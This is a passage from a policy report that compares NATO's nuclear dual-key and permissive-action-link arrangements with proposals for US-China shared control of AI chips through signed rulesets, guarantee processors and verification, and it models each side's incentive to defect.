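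American officials defined custody as enough control that it would take "an act of force" to obtain a weapon without authorization. The sentry arguably provided that much control. But in their report, which the US Department of Defense quotes at length, the visitors doubted that his presence satisfied the law against foreign possession of American nuclear weapons. They added that officials had told Congress in 1958 that nuclear components would be kept apart from aircraft and missiles.

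Even the critics disagreed about when US custody ended. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States lost exclusive custody when it attached a weapon to an allied aircraft, while Representative Chet Holifield thought it kept exclusive custody until the aircraft took off. The State and Defense departments argued that the president could allow armed allied aircraft to take off if an attack was imminent.

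The United States formally kept custody of the weapons, but NATO wanted them ready in minutes, and the arrangements that made this possible weakened American control. The approvers of AI chip rules could make the same mistake under pressure from monthly deadlines. If they left signed lifetime extensions with a data centre operator in case a negotiation overran, the operator could decide when to use them. The approvers would then lose some of their control, even though the voting rules stayed the same.

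### Locks that need an American code

Holifield told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that American custody had been "just a token". He had worried about unstable governments, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which allied officers seized the weapons. Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans, and the visitors' report recommended such devices, later known as permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. Kennedy, the new president, may not have known how serious the problem was. A 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, says that in late 1961 an official asked him whether he realised that a Belgian pilot could start a world war.

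In April 1962 Kennedy ordered urgent work on locks for nuclear weapons deployed abroad. On 6 June, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to fitting the locks to every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces. The government asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks.

The main type of lock was an electro-mechanical device inside the weapon that kept it from working until someone entered a preset number. Bombs that were hard to modify would instead get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Any level of command could hold the number.

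In a memo attached to the order, Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using a weapon without authorization in a crisis or battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would help greatly with the first aim and deter the unauthorized use described in the third. The fourth would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. FlexHEG's designers reached the same conclusion about AI chips.

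General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a hurried lock could in effect disarm his own troops. If an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut communications, the code might never arrive. The worry was reasonable, because the visitors had found that one base relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. Wiesner answered that commanders could release the code to the American custodian in an emergency. Doing so would make the weapons as ready to use as they were under the old system, but it would also bring back that system's weaknesses.

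A lock protects a weapon only as well as commanders protect the code. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports a claim that America's Strategic Air Command, which resisted the new policy, kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. Others say the zeros were for a different code.

The locks strengthened the American side of the arrangement without changing the ally's side:

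| Arrangement | What the ally controlled | What the United States controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Thor and Jupiter missiles | The missile and one launch key | The warhead and the other launch key |
| Allied aircraft on alert in 1960 | The aircraft and its pilot | An armed guard beside the weapon |
| Allied aircraft after the locks | The aircraft and its pilot | An armed guard and the code |

Permissive action links lock a bomb with a code, so an ally that overpowered the guard would have a bomb it could not easily use. Advocates of shared control over AI chips sometimes cite these links as a model, but the lock gives control to whoever holds the code, which in this case is the United States alone. Two states share control only because the ally flies the aircraft and can refuse to take part in an attack by keeping them on the ground.

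### Nuclear sharing today

NATO's shared weapons are now all bombs carried by aircraft. Governments rarely confirm details, but in 2025 outside analysts estimated that the United States had about 100 B61 bombs at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. They also thought some might have returned to Lakenheath, an American-run base in England. In peacetime, the United States keeps the codes and its personnel guard the bombs, while pilots from several host countries train to drop them. Under NATO's stated procedure, a nuclear mission needs political approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister.

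Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998. In June 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters, which it expected to receive by the end of the decade, and rejoin NATO's nuclear air mission. The fighters would carry American bombs, so Britain would again depend on an American decision to use them.

Britain does not accept this dependence for the submarines that carry its own nuclear warheads. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the government feared an attack might destroy the American leadership and leave a British commander unable to fire. The officers on each submarine therefore keep the arming material in their own safes, with a letter of instruction from the prime minister. If even a close ally wants a weapon that the United States cannot lock, a rival would probably be much less willing to let others control all its advanced chips.

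### The bargain with the Soviet Union

Nuclear sharing nearly prevented a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson wanted the treaty, but the United States was also planning a jointly run NATO nuclear force, and the Soviet Union objected to anything that might bring West Germany closer to having its own bomb.

*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes how, between 1964 and 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union resolved their dispute over NATO nuclear sharing. They reached an understanding that left NATO's existing arrangements in place but denied West Germany an independent nuclear capability. This opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else. The United States argued that sharing was compatible with the treaty because Washington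 would keep control of the weapons unless there was a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply. Critics, including Russia and China in recent years, have called the arrangement a violation.

The bargain shows that rivals can agree on who may hold the keys to a dangerous technology. Neither gave the other a key, so the Soviet Union could not veto the use of an American bomb in West Germany, and the United States could not veto the use of Soviet weapons. The agreement was fairly easy to accept because it preserved the existing situation. McDonnell compared it with two other Cold War attempts at cooperation and concluded that such efforts are more likely to last when neither side worries about the other gaining an advantage, leaders think long term, and cheating is hard to hide. Rules on AI chips would be harder to agree on because any limit could help whichever country was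 behind.

### Allies with a common enemy

NATO's members shared keys to defend themselves against the same opponent. West Germany and Italy accepted American weapons on their soil without asking when or how the United States might use them, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. China would probably not accept American-designed chips so readily.

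The allies could also tolerate weak safeguards for a while because they did not expect to fight one another. In 1960 the main fear was of a rogue pilot, a coup or sabotage, not of West Germany having joined NATO to steal bombs. The four approvers, however, would have to assume that any of them might sign the agreement while planning to escape it. NATO's experience is therefore weak evidence of whether rivals would trust a shared system, but it shows that friendly relations were not enough to make custody secure.

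### Refusing to launch and refusing to sign

If one officer refuses to turn a launch key, the missile stays on the ground. The refusal could matter a great deal in a war, but in peacetime it can continue indefinitely without changing anything. Refusing to sign a ruleset, by contrast, eventually has an effect because the old rules expire.

Dual keys are therefore a better model for approving individual training runs, where a missing signature means that the run does not start. They provide little experience of changing rules jointly, because an ally could use its key to block one missile's launch but had no vote on the design of the warhead, the codes or the future of the programme.

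The United States made some of those decisions without the ally's consent. In May 1962 its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Britain that American support for Thor would end in October 1964. Britain decided to retire the missiles, and the last squadrons closed in August 1963. To help settle the Cuban crisis, Kennedy also secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey, without telling the Turkish government. A state that wants a lasting say over AI chips would need its signature to be required for changes to the firmware and the list of approvers, as well as for each use of the chips.

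### Sixty missiles and millions of chips

The RAF kept three Thor missiles at each of 20 sites, so the United States could post a custodian wherever there was a warhead. Nobody could post a custodian beside each of the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips. Guarding data centres would be more practical. If each site held 100,000 chips, there would be only about 200 to guard, and the United States has managed nuclear weapons at hundreds of locations. But many chips are in smaller data centres, and some have no known owner.

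Even a well-guarded data centre would differ from a missile site because its staff must use and repair the equipment every day. A nuclear weapon spends nearly all its life in storage, where any unexpected activity is suspicious. Its lock only has to delay a thief until soldiers arrive, but according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, designers aim to prevent even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory from detonating it without the code.

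A chip's enclosure would need to resist a similarly skilled attacker who might own the building and have years to work. It would also have to be cheap enough to put on millions of chips. But a government that broke into one chip would gain very little computing power, whereas a single stolen bomb could destroy a city. The greater danger for chips is an attack that works on all of them.

### Identical locks, unequal power

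Kennedy's order covered both American and allied weapons, but the United States controlled all the codes. Similarly, four approvers could put identical guarantee processors in every chip while one government controlled the company that signed the firmware.

Refusal also affected the two sides unequally. If Britain had refused to launch its Thors, the United States could still have used its own bombers and missiles. If the United States had refused, Britain would have had only the weapons that carried British warheads, and other allies would have had none. The allies accepted this because they wanted American protection and, in many cases, could not have built their own nuclear weapons quickly.

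Rivals would need more equal terms than NATO allies. Separate signatures can give the United States and China equal votes, but the votes would still be unequal in practice if one country had less to fear from a lockdown because it had a large stock of ungoverned chips. The approvers would therefore have to count ungoverned chips before deciding whether a veto was fair.

### What a chip scheme should copy

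The clearest feature to copy is the two separate chains of command. Each Thor key belonged to an officer who answered to one government, and neither officer could act for the other. Each approver's signing device should likewise have its own staff, suppliers and communications.

The approvers should also follow the rule that codes stay away from the weapons when they store signed extensions and licences. If they want an emergency reserve, releasing anything from it should require as many approvals as signing a new extension or licence. This would sometimes cause delays, but an operator that could release the reserve alone would be in much the same position as the pilot in 1960.

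Nuclear engineers avoided giving every weapon the same code, because a technician repairing one might learn how to unlock them all. They considered giving each small batch its own code. Digital signatures largely solve this problem for chips, though Petrie's suggestion of different licensing keys for different batches follows the same logic.

Having several reviewers helps only if each one checks properly. In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours after crews loaded the wrong missiles onto an aircraft. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists several people who should have noticed, from the handlers in the storage area to the navigator, each of whom skipped a check or did it badly.

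The same could happen when the approvers review firmware. If each of the four has a one-in-ten chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it only once in 10,000. If three of them trust the fourth instead of checking, they will all miss it once in ten. Each approver should therefore submit its findings before seeing anyone else's. The approvers could also occasionally plant a harmless flaw in a test file to find out who is checking.

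American nuclear agencies have competing teams try to break into one another's equipment. Rival governments would have the skill and motive to do this well. Before the first chips go into service, each approving government should be free to attack a random sample, with enough time to try methods that a hostile owner might use. Getting these governments to report what they found would be difficult, since one that discovered a way around the rules might prefer to keep it secret.

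## Whether the United States and China could hold the keys together

NATO's dual keys were shared between allies, and one ally controlled every warhead. The United States and China are rivals, and neither would accept such an unequal share. Scher and colleagues treat both countries as essential to any agreement because most frontier AI development happens there. At the end of 2026, neither seems ready to let the other hold a key to chips it depends on. But some of the obstacles are technical and could shrink, and the two governments could take several smaller steps now.

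### What each side would gain

The United States decides alone which American AI chips China may buy, but it has no say in what Huawei builds. With shared keys, each country would give up sole control over the rules on its own chips in return for a veto over changes to the rules on the other's. If both countries' chips enforced a training limit of 10²⁶ operations, neither country could raise the limit in its own data centres without the other's signature.

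The country that is behind in AI has the clearer reason to want shared control of the keys. Aarne and Petrie describe two promises that a leading state could make. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, it would not use AI to get far ahead of other states. Under a sovereignty guarantee, it could keep advancing but would not build weapons that threatened them, such as missile defences good enough to cancel out their nuclear forces. Leading states would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee. Lagging states might prefer the balance-of-power guarantee, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared they would be too weak to bargain. China would therefore do best to demand a lasting vote on policy updates while it still has bargaining power.

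Sharing the keys appeals to the United States as assurance that China would stop AI development if it did. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes this answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma", in which two rivals would both benefit from a deal but neither can be sure that the other will keep it. Ammann, who helped write the flexHEG reports, argues that neither government would have to take the other's word if both used flexHEG chips with an open design and a quorum for updates.

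Rivals have managed demanding joint verification before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the START I nuclear treaty in 1991, and inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban before governments put them into a treaty. Both precedents involve checking what a rival does. Sharing the keys would let the rival help decide what a country's own computers may do, which is harder to accept.

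### A council of two governments

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 describes in detail how the two countries might govern AI together. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only initial members, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body. Every new decision would need both governments' consent, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could admit other countries later or invite them to its discussions.

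The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse. This is a manual form of joint signing, applied to individual runs.

The council's voting rule would be easy to build into chips, which would accept a new ruleset only with both founders' signatures. In the four-approver example, the European Union and the bloc of other states would have no key until the two founders admitted them. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change a training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. On governed chips, such changes could work through short-lived licences for large runs, like the emergency restrictions suggested earlier.

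If both governments must sign every update, either can weaken a limit on computation by refusing to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years to hold capability constant. If it stayed at 10²⁶, it would be about nine times looser in practice. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms to prevent this, but that restriction would be much harder to verify than a limit enforced by chips.

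Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips over time. They do not ask for shared keys. Their plan leaves control through hardware until later even though it assumes that the United States and China have agreed to halt work on superintelligence. The plan's supporters also acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

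### What each side would give up

An equal veto sets back the leading country more, because it has more progress to lose. Daley argues that monitoring appeals to both sides only if neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A state that expects lasting dominance has little reason to warn its rival about a large training run, let alone ask permission. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Giving China a veto over American training runs would contradict that policy.

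Each country would also give its rival some power over computers that matter for defence. The same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To check a training limit, an inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley notes that these facts could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

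Exempting military computers is the obvious compromise, but it could defeat the agreement. An exempt site with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Each side would therefore want to inspect the other's exempt sites, which the other would be least willing to open.

Daley describes how this can turn into a cycle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the fear of spying worse. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismologists' estimates. The treaty signed that year did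 not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

This argument would be easier to make about governance keys, because a sceptical senator or general could ask for proof that no flaw existed anywhere in the chip, its enclosure or the signing devices, and no engineer could provide it.

### The H20 dispute and trust in hardware

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, and its security chief published his argument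 against kill switches a few days later.

The episode shows how little evidence a government needs to distrust a rival's hardware, though it reveals little about what was inside the H20. American proposals to add controls to chips were enough to make China suspicious of chips that, according to Nvidia, had none. Nvidia could not give the same answer about a chip governed by shared keys, because that chip would contain a mechanism that could stop it. Its makers would have to persuade China that nobody could use the mechanism without a Chinese signature.

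Aarne and Petrie accept that an open design may not settle such doubts, because inspectors can miss a subtle weakness. They cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A flaw would be harder to hide if the two countries designed the hardware together and had to justify every choice. The enclosure probably needs joint design most, because physical defences are harder to verify mathematically than code.

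If the two countries could not work together that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every chip would contain both. The device would lock down if any of their outputs differed. An American backdoor that allowed a forbidden training run would then fail, because the Chinese processor would not authorize the run. Separate, nested enclosures could protect the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

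This protects against cheating better than it protects against sabotage. If either processor contained a hidden command to give a wrong answer, its maker could lock every chip just by causing a mismatch. A third processor, built by the European Union for example, would allow a majority vote:

| Design | Hidden flaw that allows a forbidden run | Hidden flaw that stops a permitted run |
|---|---|---|
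| One processor | The run goes ahead | The chip stops |
| Two processors that must agree | The other processor blocks the run | The chip stops |
| Three processors with a majority vote | The other two block the run | The other two keep the chip running |

At the same rate, the third processor would bring the cost to about 15%. China would also have to trust the European Union not to collude with the United States. A mistake in a shared specification would cause all three processors to make the same error.

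A cheaper option is for each country to design the enclosures around the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be hard to break. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because the designer could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

### Chips that China makes itself

An agreement that covered only American-designed chips would bind the United States much more tightly than China. Suppose all American AI computing runs on governed chips, while China's is split evenly between governed imports and ungoverned Huawei chips. If a ruleset expired without an extension, the United States would lose all its AI computing and China would lose half. China could then refuse to sign the extension and wait for the United States to give way.

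China is moving in this direction. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne, although as US treasury secretary he has an interest in saying so.

The remedy is to put guarantee processors in Chinese chips too, and find the chips that don't have them. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a monitored site. They don't expect voluntary declarations to be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. American inspectors would also need access to chip factories that China built partly to escape American control.

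As China's chips improve, each side's interest in a deal will change. While China depends on imports, the United States can restrict its supply through export rules and has little reason to share control. Once China can supply itself, export rules will be much less effective and the United States will have more reason to bargain, but China will need American chips less. Shared keys may have their best chance when Chinese chips are good enough to worry the United States but too scarce to meet China's needs.

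Chips might also become less important to AI progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms and more efficient use of models, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite limited access to chips. If that trend continues, both governments could be negotiating over a control that matters less each year. But large training runs still need many thousands of chips, so joint limits on them would have some value for now.

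### The incentive to defect

Suppose both countries' chips were covered and the hardware worked. Each government would still have to prefer staying in the agreement to breaking it. Aarne and Petrie's model of two blocs, used earlier to weigh exit clauses, assumes that once one bloc catches the other breaking the rules, both race without restrictions. It has four quantities:

- The value of the agreement to each bloc, which they set at 1.
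- *W*, the value of winning the race compared with staying in the agreement.
- *c*, the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI. Catastrophe and losing the race are both worth 0.
- *p*, the probability that the first bloc to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Defecting is worth *W* if the race avoids catastrophe and the defector wins, so the agreement is stable when:

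*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

With the earlier figures of *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1, this holds as long as *p* is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. Aarne and Petrie based the 10% risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%.

Suppose first that the two countries only verify each other's behaviour. China detects an American violation within weeks and drops its own restraints, so the United States has a 60% chance of winning. Defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, and the United States does better to stay in. Now suppose that joint keys, meant to reassure China, control both countries' chips, and American engineers have found a way around them. China cannot loosen the controls on its own chips without an American signature, and its engineers need a year to find a similar flaw.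 If this raises the American chance of winning to 85%, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.15, and the agreement breaks down.

The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement (*W* = 2), then with a 10% risk of catastrophe the agreement is stable only when *p* is below 56%, barely above even odds. Aarne and Petrie say *W* might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for states that value territory and resources in proportion to their size. They chose 1.5 because they think governments care less about further gains than about keeping what they have. The value of *W* is the weakest part of the argument for stability, and nobody has measured it for either country.

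If the risk of catastrophe, *c*, is high enough, even a side that is certain to win should not defect. Aarne and Petrie give this cutoff as 1/*W*, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/*W*. At *W* = 1.5, the cutoff is a 33% risk of catastrophe, rather than the 67% given by the printed formula.

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it is, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than see both countries destroyed. If losing were worth 0.2, the 74% limit on *p* would fall to 70%. The model also leaves out partial cheating, which could cause many of the real disputes. For example, a government might research how to break the chips but never use the results.

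By the same arithmetic, concessions from the laggard might bring in a reluctant leader. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, values victory at 2 and sees a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to the leader and 0.36 to the laggard. An equal agreement, worth 1 to each, would leave the leader worse off than racing. But the agreement's total value is 2, compared with 1.8 for the race, so the laggard could in principle give up 0.5 and both would still do better than by racing. This assumes that one side gains as much from a concession as the other loses, which is rarely true between governments. Still, China has things to trade, including its exports of gallium, germanium and antimony.

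### Where relations stand in December 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

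Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the preparatory talks left out chip export controls. The two governments were therefore discussing AI risks separately from the hardware they might use to control those risks.

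In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The promise covers how each country will use its own forces, and Bessent did not describe any way to check it. In a speech before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

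Trump and Xi were far apart on AI regulation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed robust regulation of AI, while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control. A jointly signed ruleset would be about as robust as regulation can get, since a company could not break it even if it was willing to pay a fine.

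On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi held talks, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The talks did not resolve the dispute, as Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

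These rules give China an idea of what to expect if Washington alone held the key. American policy has also changed repeatedly. Trump scrapped his predecessor's main chip export rule in May 2025 and later allowed sales of the H200 with a 25% tariff, while Congress pushed for tighter controls. Chatham House complains that even America's allies cannot plan around such changes. China could reasonably see this as a reason to want a vote on policy updates or to stop buying American chips.

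Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their most urgent business is probably the trade truce, which they must extend by 10 January. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) described plans to use the summit as a setting for their talks. American officials had already pared back the summit's agenda by then. Nothing announced so far suggests that the two leaders will discuss joint control of chips.

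### Smaller steps

Four arrangements would give the two governments some of the experience or assurance that shared keys would provide:

| Step | Who could restrict a rival's chips | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly signed notices | Nobody | Practice in agreeing on one text and signing it | It limits no computation |
| Shared test facility | Nobody | Evidence about which devices survive attack | Each side can hide its best attacks |
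| Parallel national keys | Nobody | Evidence that both countries' chips run the same rules | Either can change its own rules at any time |
| Third-party holder | Possibly the third party | A way to break a deadlock | One government may lose its veto |

The United States and China could begin by jointly signing notices on the new incident channel. Each government would sign its alerts so that the other could detect a forgery, and both would sign a regular statement of the incidents they agreed had happened. Chips would not act on these messages. The governments would still have to agree on exact wording, because a joint signature requires identical files. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text of the September agreement, which refers to "Super Intelligence", and the Chinese text, which refers to "AI". The two texts have different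 hashes, so a single signature could not cover both.

A test facility would do more to answer the technical objections. Daley proposes that agencies, companies and independent scientists test what monitoring systems can detect, what secrets they leak and how quickly they give warning. The teams would agree in advance on which threats to test and repeat one another's experiments. Work could begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises, in short cycles, since AI is changing too fast for another 20-year programme. For governance keys, the facility could let Chinese and American engineers attack each other's guarantee processors. This could expose flaws in a device before millions of chips relied on it. Surviving the attacks would be useful but inconclusive evidence that a device was secure, because both teams might keep their best methods secret.

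With parallel national keys, each government would sign rules for its own chips. The two would agree on the same rules, and the chips' signed reports would let each government check which rules the other's chips were running. Aarne and Petrie consider this kind of verification-based agreement more stable. But either country could drop the limits overnight and turn all its chips to forbidden work. The chips could slow this down by rejecting any higher limit until it had been in a public log for 30 days, which would give the rival a month's warning but no veto.

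The value of a third-party keyholder depends on what it may decide. Suppose Singapore held a third key and any two of the three signatures were enough. Singapore and either large state could then outvote the other, so neither large state would have a veto. If Singapore could sign only when both governments had asked it to, its signature would add little to theirs, and its key would be one more that could be stolen. A third party would be more useful for narrow tasks, such as extending the current ruleset for a month when the two governments had missed a deadline.

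The two governments would probably do best to start with notices and joint testing, then adopt parallel keys once chips can report reliably on their own rules. They could try a real joint key on a small research cluster in a third country, with perhaps a thousand chips that accept only rulesets both have signed. This would show them how often they missed deadlines and how they handled urgent patches, without putting their own data centres at risk.

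### What would change each side's mind

The United States would have to become less confident of winning, or more afraid of the race itself. The model gives a rough idea of how afraid. This table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be before a leading state does better in an equal agreement than in a race:

| Leader's chance of winning | Winning is worth 1.5 | Winning is worth 2 | Winning is worth 3 |
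|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Any risk | 17% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% | 58% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% | 63% |

A Chinese model that matched the best American ones would move the United States up the table. A serious AI accident could raise officials' estimate of the risk. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. He therefore appears to be near the bottom right of the table at present, with a low estimate of the danger. American officials would also need to see guarantee processors working in Chinese chips, with inspectors in the factories.

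China's doubts have more to do with control. It would want its own engineers to build part of every guarantee processor, including those in American data centres, and proof that the United States could not shut down Chinese chips on its own. It would also need reason to think that an agreement would outlast the president who signed it. According to China Money Network, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, but the chips and their keys would probably still be in use after both had left office.
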